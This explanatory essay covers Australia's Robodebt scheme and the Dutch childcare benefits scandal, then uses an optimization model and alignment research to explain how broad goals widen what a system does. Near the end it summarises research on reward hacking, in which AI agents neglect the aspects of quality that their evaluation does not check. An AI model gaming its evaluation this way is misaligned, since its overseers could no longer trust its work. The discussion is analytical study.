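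The online system, called Online Compliance Intervention, started in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases. From September the department sent about 20,000 notifications a week, contacting as many people each week as it had previously investigated in a year. It estimated it would carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. That estimate covers one year's expected work, while the 866,857 discrepancies in the original proposal were mismatches in the first three years of tax data.

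Some of the early failures were ordinary software errors. The system sometimes deleted earnings people had already declared, and it could count the same pay twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Officials had not tested the screens with users and had planned to do so in 2017. Programmers could correct these faults, but averaging was what the designers intended the software to do. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

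### Growth after the warnings

In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, to explain why averaging produced wrong results. The royal commission concluded that the scheme was clearly unfair and probably illegal by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

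Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 and made it easier to use. It also improved its letters and stopped automatically adding the penalty for people who responded, but it kept averaging as the default. Meanwhile, ministers defended the scheme as unchanged. The royal commission found that Tudge had used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power.

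The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance of stopping the scheme that year. The Department of Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new opinion by an in-house lawyer, who thought officials could use averaging "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no legislation or case for this. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning but claimed Human Services had since changed the process by letting people correct the tax data. The proposal had always included that opportunity.

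In April 2017 Glenn reported that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. By that standard, the false debt of A$5,850 in the example is accurate if the department has only an annual total. Glenn also rejected critics' use of a 20 per cent "error rate", which was the share of cases in which no debt followed after the recipient made contact. That share was about the same under the manual process. Glenn was right that it did not measure errors, but it could not show that the debts were sound either, because people who never replied could not have their debts corrected.

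Glenn recommended that the department fully evaluate the system before expanding it, and that any further rollout proceed in small steps. Officials and ministers still cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

About 81 per cent of Robodebt's reviews took place after the date by which the royal commission thought the problems were plain. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews under the first online system, before 2017, then 681,292 from early 2017 under a version called Employment Income Confirmation and 247,459 from October 2018 under one called Check and Update Past Income. A design error cannot explain why officials carried out more than 900,000 further reviews, though it might explain how the scheme began.

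After the online system failed, the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. This did not restore the old safeguard, because helping someone fill in an online form is a different job from deciding whether there is enough evidence for a debt. The department also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report.

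When recipients challenged their debts, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, sometimes set the debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services then recalculated those debts using other evidence but went on averaging everyone else's income. It should have referred the decisions to the Department of Social Services for a possible appeal but did not, so it avoided a more authoritative ruling. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

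In August 2018 the Department of Social Services received draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that the government could not determine someone's benefit by averaging income reported to the tax office. Officials never had the draft finalized and did not act on it.

### The Amato case

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt in Masterton's case, because Masterton had not earned a steady income. Human Services recalculated the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defending averaging in court and obtaining a ruling. It also took steps to get advice from the Solicitor-General.

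The Solicitor-General wrote in that advice, in September 2019, that averaged tax data could not establish that a person owed a debt, or how much, without further evidence that they had earned a consistent fortnightly income over exactly the periods their employer had reported. The government then settled Amato's case, and as part of the settlement the Federal Court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

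Under the Social Security Act, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so officials needed evidence about particular fortnights before concluding that someone had been overpaid. An annual total does not provide that evidence, because it is compatible with many patterns of work, including one in which the person earned nothing while on benefit, and a recipient's failure to reply does not provide it either. The debts were therefore unlawful even if some recipients had been overpaid.

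On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* therefore dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. Some government documents date its end to 2020, when the government agreed to refund or cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The Solicitor-General had recently warned the government that it was bound to lose the central claim in a class action, which recipients had begun on the day of the November announcement.

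### What the inquiries found

The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation. It also found that the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner, the appeals tribunal and the office that coordinates government legal services had failed to hinder the scheme. It described the evidence of actual welfare fraud as minuscule. It held that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled.

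The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its report on Operation Myrtleford in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, misled the Department of Social Services about averaging. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

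The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, the former departmental head Kathryn Campbell, the former chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert, who the royal commission had found also misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

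The Commission examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and asked only whether each person's conduct was corrupt under its own legislation, so someone it cleared may still have made serious mistakes. According to Information Age, the Commission also blamed wider failings, including "profound ignorance" of social security law within Human Services, the exclusion of the department's lawyers from the design work and an unrealistic timetable. But the two deceptions were especially important to the scheme's growth because each kept information from people who could have limited it. Cabinet could have refused the proposal or sought legislation, and the Ombudsman could have publicly questioned the scheme's legality while most of the reviews were still to come.

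Justice Murphy made his "stuff-up" remark in 2021, before the royal commission uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had not seen. The recipients used these documents to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. To win, they had to show that officials acted beyond their powers, and that the officials knew of or recklessly disregarded both this and the likely harm. Justice Beach thought this hard to prove in general, but considered the case stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known. The parties settled before trial, so no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance.

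### Debts, people and settlements

Justice Beach found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It never collected the remaining A$1 billion or so. The royal commission's earlier totals were slightly lower, at A$1.751 billion in debts and A$746 million in refunds, also to about 381,000 people.

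The number of people affected depends on who is counted. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. That figure may include people who received a letter but never had an averaged debt. The class action had a separate category for people whose debts rested on income details they had supplied in response to a letter. They are not eligible for compensation, although some objected that the letters had caused them anguish too. The 1.15 million figure counts reviews rather than people, and the department could review one person more than once. Not every review led to a debt.

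In June 2021 the Federal Court approved the first settlement, which added A$112 million to the refunds. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain members of the class action, including their legal costs. Two members sought to appeal in 2024, relying on the royal commission's evidence, which led to a second settlement that Justice Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more under this settlement, made up of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Together, the two settlements come to as much as A$660.5 million.

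SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the two settlements and all the debts that the government refunded or cancelled. But the cancelled debts were never really owed, so giving them up did not cost the government money it was entitled to. The refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion, and more than half of that is money the government had taken from recipients. The A$1.4 billion excludes the cost of running the scheme.

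About 125,000 people have registered for the new compensation, according to SBS News. Justice Beach mentioned about 116,000, probably because that count left out some late registrations. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss if the government recovered money from them on a wholly averaged debt. Those who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone who wants more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers, for the first time, people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

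The final amounts are still uncertain. The compensation fund must also pay Omni Bridgeway, which financed the appeal and received A$35 million. In August, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company was challenging the decision to halve its A$71 million commission. As of October 2026, Services Australia expected the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Any compensation left over will go back to the government.

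## How did Dutch childcare benefit checks turn into fraud accusations?

Unlike Robodebt's software, which calculated debts itself, the Dutch software only picked out childcare benefit applications for an official to read. The tax authority still demanded huge repayments from parents who had made a small mistake or none at all. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the tax authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018. Much of the harm came from what the law allowed officials to do, and seemed to require them to do, once they had opened a file.

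The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Its share ranges from 33.3 per cent for families on high incomes to 96 per cent for those on low ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Toeslagen, the benefits office within the tax authority, pays the money in advance, calculates the exact entitlement later, and may then ask parents to repay some of the money. About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020.

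### Pay first, check later

The benefits office had eight weeks to pay, so it usually sent the money before checking the claim. Politicians chose this arrangement when they set up the system. It helped parents who could not wait for their money, but it also made false claims easy. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described this conflict between service and fraud control in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The authority found that from 2011 political choices led the office to focus increasingly on fraud.

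A case known as the "Bulgarian fraud" strengthened this shift. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and opened bank accounts for them. It then claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The losses were about €10 million, according to a University of Antwerp case summary. In 2013 Parliament passed a law to intensify checks on benefits and taxes, widen the use of fines and criminal law, and strengthen debt collection.

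The tax authority also had to collect enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, according to Amnesty International, which cites the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020. The amount collected is a poor measure of fraud prevented, because €10,000 from a parent who forgot to sign a contract counts as much as €10,000 from a criminal gang. Collecting from the parent is also much easier, because the parent has a known address and probably a job.

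### How the model chose files

In 2013 the benefits office began using a *risk classification model*, a program that ranked applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake. The office's director told investigators that the model was meant to catch mistakes before the office paid, so that parents would not face large repayments after the end of the year.

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which it compared on a few dozen *indicators*, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator. Every month the model used it to score each new or changed application from 0 to 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones. An application can be incorrect because someone lied or misread a form, so a high score was not evidence of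 fraud.

Staff told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, although in principle they checked everything that scored above 0.8. They must often have received more than 100 a month, since the model selected childcare cases at least 26,054 times before the office stopped using it in July 2020. The office skipped high-scoring applications if nothing in them had changed, if it had checked them recently, or if they were already the subject of an objection.

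When the model selected an application, the office could postpone its decision, which delayed the payment. It usually wrote to the parent to ask for documents, and an official then reviewed the file. If everything was in order, the office paid the benefit and any arrears.

The official did not know why the model had selected the file, and so had to look for anything that might be wrong with it. Withholding the reason may have prevented some prejudice, because the official could not see when nationality had raised the score and hold that against the applicant. Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

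The office stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of the 26,054 childcare selections, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. The increases fit the model's original purpose of correcting mistakes in either direction. It is harder to tell how many of the stopped benefits involved real errors, because the office applied the law so strictly.

### How nationality entered the score

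One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. Someone with Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Anyone without Dutch nationality got a higher score, though this alone could not put them at the top of the list.

Nationality matters for childcare benefit because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. A German registered with a Dutch municipality qualifies, and so does a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit, but the indicator raised their scores as much as those of people who had no right to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the office could have combined nationality with registration or residence status, which would have been more accurate and less intrusive. It concluded that the indicator was unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, and that it discriminated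 by nationality.

The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016. Staff removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict mistakes, and would presumably have kept it otherwise.

Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling, because people often treat nationality as part of ethnicity. The data protection authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It reasoned that nationality is at most a hint of ethnic origin, and it found no sign that the office intended to sort people by race or could have foreseen that it would. Both agree that the model treated people worse for not being Dutch. The government accepted the authority's conclusions, as the junior finance minister later reminded Parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The authority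 fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the office's handling of nationality, according to the trade publication Computable.

Income also affected the score. According to the magazine LINDA, the finance ministry confirmed that low income had been an indicator at various times since at least March 2016, while a higher income lowered the risk. Poorer families were therefore more likely to face a check, and they had more to lose from one because they received larger benefits.

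### From a small mistake to a full year's debt

Suppose a nursery charges a low-income family €12,000 a year. The state pays 96 per cent, or €11,520, and the parents owe the remaining €480 but pay only €400. A proportionate correction would reduce the benefit to 96 per cent of the €11,920 actually paid, which is €11,443.20. The parents would have to return €76.80.

The benefits office instead held that parents who had not paid their full contribution had no right to any benefit, so this family would owe the whole €11,520. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. A high-income family that made the same mistake with the same nursery would owe about €4,000, because it had received less.

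The office could also treat the size of the debt as evidence against the parents. According to Amnesty International, officials could label someone a fraudster however minor the error. If a person with that label had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking what the person had intended. It used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

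Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments. In the example, the parents underpaid by €80 and owed €11,520 under the all-or-nothing rule, a debt large enough to count as a sign of bad faith. Bouwmeester adds that fines could reach 100 per cent of the supposed fraud. Some families could no longer pay the rent or mortgage and lost their homes.

According to the University of Antwerp, officials read the act on income-related benefits as barring the office from adjusting a repayment to the seriousness of the mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading several times. In October 2019 the court changed its position and held that the act did allow proportionate repayments, which meant that officials and judges had spent years enforcing a rule the act did not require.

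### The search for organized fraud

Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used, and the model was not involved. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch acronym CAF, to investigate *facilitators*, people who organized fraud for others. The team often focused on nurseries and childminding agencies.

An investigation began with a tip, for example from the police, the public health service or another part of the tax authority. The tip might be that a childminder's hours were inconsistent, or that someone had logged in to many people's accounts from one internet address. Staff then retrieved data on all the parents involved and summarized it in a short document called a *quick-scan*. They met every two weeks to decide what to do next, relying mainly on experience because they had no fixed policy. Another team could then go through the parents'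 claims one by one.

The standard template for these data requests included nationality, so staff received it even when they had not asked for it. They made 213 such requests between May 2018 and February 2019. They believed a group of parents who shared a nationality, a neighbourhood or family ties might be a sign of organized fraud. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that nationality data had ever helped an investigation.

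In two cases from 2014, the benefits office searched for everyone of one nationality. One began when tax officials found false deductions for charitable gifts in 120 to 150 people's tax returns, and traced the returns to an internet address at a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They suspected someone was exploiting Ghanaians. The benefits office then retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013, although the original fraud had nothing to do with childcare. Its analysts found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and thought location was a more likely explanation.

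Amnesty International describes this as an investigation of all 6,047 people. The tax authority told the data protection authority that it had not investigated them further, but the data protection authority could not confirm this. In the other case, after two identity numbers from an earlier fraud became active again, the office retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. It judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters.

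A nursery in Almere complained that the tax authority had stopped benefits for half its parents, almost all of foreign origin. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that officials kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to the tax information service Nextens. When the data protection authority asked about this in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that the reply had been wrong or incomplete.

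These searches used second nationality, but the risk classification model never did. Accounts of the scandal often confuse the two. Bouwmeester, for example, writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities with a second nationality.

### How suspicion spread

The tax authority also kept a list of possible fraudsters called FSV, the Dutch abbreviation for "fraud signalling facility". Staff had copied reports of suspected fraud into it from an older system and never deleted any. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) counted half a million reports from 2000 to 2020, involving at least 244,273 people. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* gives the later figure of 270,000. When an investigation cleared someone, staff often failed to record this, so the person remained under suspicion.

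Employees could export reports from the list in bulk. Investigators found no rules on what employees could export and no checks afterwards (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023). The main limit was the software, which crashed when someone tried to export more than about 20,000 to 30,000 reports at once. Without rules or checks, an old suspicion could reach colleagues who had no way of knowing whether it was still true.

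The data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the list. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, published by the body that coordinates data protection authorities in the European Union, gives the breakdown:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No statutory basis for processing the data | €1,000,000 |
| No specific description of the purpose in advance | €750,000 |
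| Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
| Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| Waiting over a year to consult the internal privacy supervisor | €450,000 |
| Keeping data far too long | €250,000 |

The finance minister disputed none of the facts, according to the fine decision by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The missing statutory basis and the missing purpose matter most for mandate creep. If nobody has said what a list is for, neither its users nor their supervisors can tell when it is being used for something else.

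Staff at the benefits office also used the model's risk scores for other purposes. In 2022 the office found that staff had attached the scores to reports of abuse for a screening team that helped to start CAF investigations. Staff had also used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies, and in the office's own inquiries into possible terrorist financing. The accounting firm PwC examined this wider use in *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) ("Investigation into the use of risk scores from the risk classification model").

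An investigator may take a high score next to someone's name as support for a suspicion that they finance terrorism, even though the score was designed only to estimate whether a benefit application contains a mistake. The score could therefore affect people in ways its designers had not tested, well beyond its stated purpose of preventing repayments.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

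Amnesty International focuses on the model but does not blame it for all the harm. Its main complaints are that the model discriminated, that selection could interrupt a family's income before anyone had found a mistake, and that neither officials nor parents could see why a family had been selected. Parents who did not know what they were suspected of could not easily prove their innocence.

The University of Antwerp makes the stronger claim, in its summary, that a program automatically stopped benefits over the slightest mistake and that no official reviewed the cases of people whom the risk model selected. But the data protection authority found, from documents, interviews and inspections of the office's systems, that officials assessed the selected applications by hand. The office could delay a payment before this review, which may explain part of the disagreement.

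The Antwerp summary also argues that officials taught the model their own prejudice, since their searches for foreigners gave it more foreign examples to learn from. This is plausible, because staff kept adding examples of incorrect applications, presumably including some that were "incorrect" only on the all-or-nothing view. But if the bias had simply reinforced itself, the nationality indicator should have become more useful over time, and retraining showed that it became less useful. Removing the indicator did not necessarily make the model fair, because a 2022 analysis found that another indicator, connected with citizen service numbers, also had a discriminatory effect.

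One argument for blaming the law and the manual investigations is that the model selected too few people for childcare benefit checks to account for the estimated 26,000 victims. It selected 20,022 different people, many of whom lost nothing. The comparison is rough because staff also used the scores elsewhere, but it suggests that many parents came under suspicion in some other way. The tax authority also said that it never used the model to choose CAF cases, only to add information to tips it had already received.

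The office also used a risk classification model for housing benefit. The model selected 59,987 people for checks, three times as many as for childcare benefit, and officials stopped the benefit in the same share of cases, 39 per cent. Yet the scandal was about childcare benefit. Unlike housing benefit, it involved large annual sums, a parental contribution that could invalidate the whole claim, and agencies through which investigators could reach many families at once. The comparison is not conclusive, because the harm to housing benefit recipients may have received less attention, but it suggests that risk scoring alone was not enough to cause a disaster of this kind.

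The model probably affected whom the office checked more than how badly it treated them. If the office had used the same model but made proportionate corrections, foreign and poor applicants would still have faced unfair checks and delays, but the family in the example would have owed €76.80. Without the model, the office could still have reclaimed €11,520 after a tip about the family's nursery.

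Parliament had knowingly passed tougher fraud laws, so some of the harsh treatment was not mandate creep. The creep is clearer where the tax authority acted without Parliament's approval. It kept the FSV list without a legal basis, used nationality where the law gave no reason to, inferred intent from the size of a debt, and reused risk scores in fraud investigations. The all-or-nothing rule falls in between, since the courts approved it for years. An official advisory committee concluded in reports of 2019 and 2020 that the benefits office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them.

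### Inquiries and compensation

Several people and institutions had warned of problems before the scandal became national news. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticized the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. In 2016 and 2017 four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Bouwmeester argues that weak control by Parliament and the courts helped cause the scandal and prolonged it.

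The House of Representatives set up an investigation committee in July 2020. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence, and that strict, highly automated enforcement had left little room for individual circumstances. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

In 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services reported structural shortcomings in the use of risk-based checks, which had led to unequal treatment and privacy violations, according to the Tweede Kamer, the House of Representatives. The inquiry also rejected the idea that the state must choose between protecting privacy and fighting fraud. It examined the risk classification model and other systems, including SyRI, a program for detecting welfare fraud that a Dutch court had ruled unlawful in 2020. The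 data protection authority has continued to supervise the tax authority more intensively than usual, and in March 2026 it sent the government a new assessment of how the tax authority organizes privacy protection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026)).

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the payment, according to Amnesty International. Those payments total at least €570 million. By June 2026 there were more than 70,000 applications, according to *KOT scheme*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register on the software that helps process them. Some applicants do not qualify, so the number of recognized victims is lower.

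The software sorts applicants into likely, possible and unlikely victims. It considers how much money the tax authority reclaimed from a parent, whether the parent was part of an investigation like those of the CAF team, and whether the parent had the label of intent or gross negligence. That label once stopped parents from repaying in instalments, but it now helps them to claim compensation. Staff assess the possible and unlikely victims by hand, which has meant long waits for some.

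## Why does optimizing a broad goal widen what a system does?

A system that pursues a broad goal can widen its reach because of how optimization works. This can happen without the concerns about careers, budgets and ministers that the officials behind Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal had. An *optimizer* is a procedure that compares the actions in the set *A* of actions that nobody has ruled out and picks the action *a* with the highest score *S*(*a*).

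Suppose reading a claimant's bank records would recover one more dollar. The optimizer will read them unless the loss of privacy lowers its score or a rule excludes that action from its options. A harm that changes neither the score nor the options has no effect on what the optimizer does, however large the harm is. Real offices and AI systems seldom optimize this strictly, but a goal still makes them more likely to act this way.

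### A million files and a falling cost

A hypothetical agency ranks one million benefit files by how much money it expects to recover from each. The expected recovery falls steadily from $1,000 for the top file to nothing for the bottom one, so a file at rank fraction *x* (0 at the top, 1 at the bottom) should bring in 1,000(1 − *x*) dollars. The agency wants to recover as much as possible after paying for the reviews, so it works down the list as long as the next file should bring in more than the cost of reviewing it, *c*.

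If caseworkers review files at $900 each, the agency stops at *x* = 0.1, after 100,000 files. Software then cuts the cost to $50, and the agency continues to *x* = 0.95, or 950,000 files. The goal is the same, but the programme now reaches nine and a half times as many people. The agency's net recovery rises from $5 million to about $451 million, which its managers would probably call a success. Anyone who approved the goal when a review cost $900 may have expected about 100,000 reviews. The price of labour had acted as an unwritten limit, much as it did before Robodebt's volume grew.

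The agency could include harm in its calculation. Lower-ranked files might rest on weaker evidence, so reviewing them would lead to more false accusations. If the agency values this harm at 500*x* dollars per file, it keeps reviewing files only while 1,000(1 − *x*) − 500*x* is greater than *c*. At a cost of $50 per file, it now stops at about 633,000 files.

Alternatively, the law could forbid the agency from demanding money without direct evidence of a debt. If the agency holds such evidence for 20 per cent of the files, it can make at most 200,000 demands and has no financial reason to review the other files. The table assumes that the files with direct evidence are the highest-ranked.

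| Cost of a review | Files reviewed, recovery only | With a harm term of 500*x* | With the evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 100,000 | 67,000 | 100,000 |
| $50 | 950,000 | 633,000 | 200,000 |
| $0 | 1,000,000 | 667,000 | 200,000 |

The harm term cuts the number of reviews by a third at every cost, but the number still grows nine and a half times when the cost falls from $900 to $50. The evidence rule caps the number at 200,000. The rule has no effect when reviews cost $900, so the people who designed the original programme might not have seen a need for it.

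### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied incomplete goals in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values, which for a benefits office might include money recovered, accuracy and privacy. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score on that goal for as long as it can.

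Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the goal will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose privacy is missing from the goal and still above its minimum. The machine could then give up a little more privacy and use the freed resources to raise something in the goal, so it would not yet have settled.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level. First, for every level of well-being, the set of possible states that reach it must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough.

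They illustrate this with a system that ranks online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total value rises at first but ends lower than it started.

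That early rise means a public agency can do good by pursuing an incomplete goal, up to a point. A fraud team that has time for only the worst cases may never get past that point. The theorem's most alarming conclusion also depends on how far the missing attributes can fall. In the ranking example they stop at zero, which limits the loss. The loss is much greater when a family loses its home over a false debt. The model also assumes that every attribute uses up a shared resource, which is not always true. A clearer letter, for example, might recover more money and save claimants trouble.

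### Goals as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers encountered this problem earlier in contracts between people. A *complete contingent contract* would say what someone must do, and what they would receive, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why hardly anyone can write one. People don't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. People also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate later or to let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in the goals of AI systems for much the same reasons.

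Human contracts work despite their gaps because they have implied terms. Someone paid a fixed amount for each box they carry across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because they know they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Similarly, a caseworker told to cut improper payments also brings legal training and professional habits to the job. Australian officers used to look for better evidence before averaging anyone's income, a step the online system left out.

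AI agents built on language models can supply some implied terms because they learned from text full of human norms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes asking GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But almost everyone agrees about that case. Common sense is a poor guide to whether a fraud agent may read a claimant's electricity bills, because that depends on data protection law and on what a legislature approved.

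Incomplete goals also distort effort. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that is hard to measure. Paying teachers a fixed salary may therefore be better than paying them by their students' test scores. Likewise, an agency that cannot measure the accuracy of the debts it claims might do better with a weaker reward for recovering money.

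Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that an agent with limited effort will generally neglect the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, even if it partly shares its designer's aims. They argue that tools make the problem worse, because an agent can misuse each tool and each pair of tools. If every pair matters, evaluators have at least 55 things to check when an agent has 10 tools, and at least 210 when it has 20. Unless spending on evaluation keeps pace, evaluators will cover a shrinking share of what could go wrong. This doesn't necessarily increase the danger, though, since many of the combinations may hardly matter.

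### Pricing a harm and forbidding an action

The harm term in the file example is a *penalty*. It lowers an action's score, but the system can still choose that action. The evidence rule is a *constraint*, which rules out any action that violates it, however high the action would score.

If the agency can estimate the harm correctly, a penalty works better than the evidence rule. Suppose a review costs $50, the actual harm is 500*x*, and each dollar recovered counts as a dollar of public benefit. The programme then produces a net benefit of about $301 million under the penalty. Under the evidence rule it produces $160 million, because the agency doesn't review many files that are worth reviewing.

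If the real harm is 3,000*x* but the agency still believes it is 500*x*, then with the penalty it reviews the same 633,000 files and causes a net loss of about $201 million. With the evidence rule, the programme still produces a net benefit of $110 million. The rule does better here because applying it doesn't require an estimate of the harm. A cap of 633,000 reviews, calculated from the same mistaken estimate, would have failed as badly as the penalty.

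Economists have studied a similar choice in pollution policy. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates a 1974 result about regulators who are unsure what it will cost firms to pollute less. A tax fixes the price of pollution and lets the quantity vary, while a limit fixes the quantity. The limit is better if the benefit of each further reduction changes more steeply than its cost, and the tax is better if the cost changes more steeply. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, found that limits are more efficient when regulators are severely uncertain about how steeply the costs rise. By analogy, an agency that doesn't know how far the cost of its reviews will fall should prefer a limit if the harm increases quickly as it works down the list. Weitzman notes that a well-chosen combination does at least as well as either instrument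 alone, so the agency could also charge itself for harm within the 200,000 files that the evidence rule allows.

Penalties are also hard to set at the right level. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a program to sort examples into two classes, with the requirement that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights, from very small to very large. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. They then used a method that adjusts the weight during training to make the program meet the requirement, and it reached the target with 15 of the 20 settings they tried. The program trained this way classified 84 per cent of the examples correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest to the target. They accept that a finer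 search might have found a penalty that worked.

Their argument about accountability bears more directly on mandate creep. A system either meets a stated limit or doesn't, so outsiders can check it, and relaxing the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty can pass for technical tuning. If the agency in the example halved its harm term to 250*x*, then at a cost of $50 it would review 760,000 files, about 127,000 more than before, and ministers might never hear of the change. Officials can also loosen constraints quietly by reinterpreting them. An evidence rule would not have stopped Robodebt if officials had been free to decide that an averaged annual income was direct evidence.

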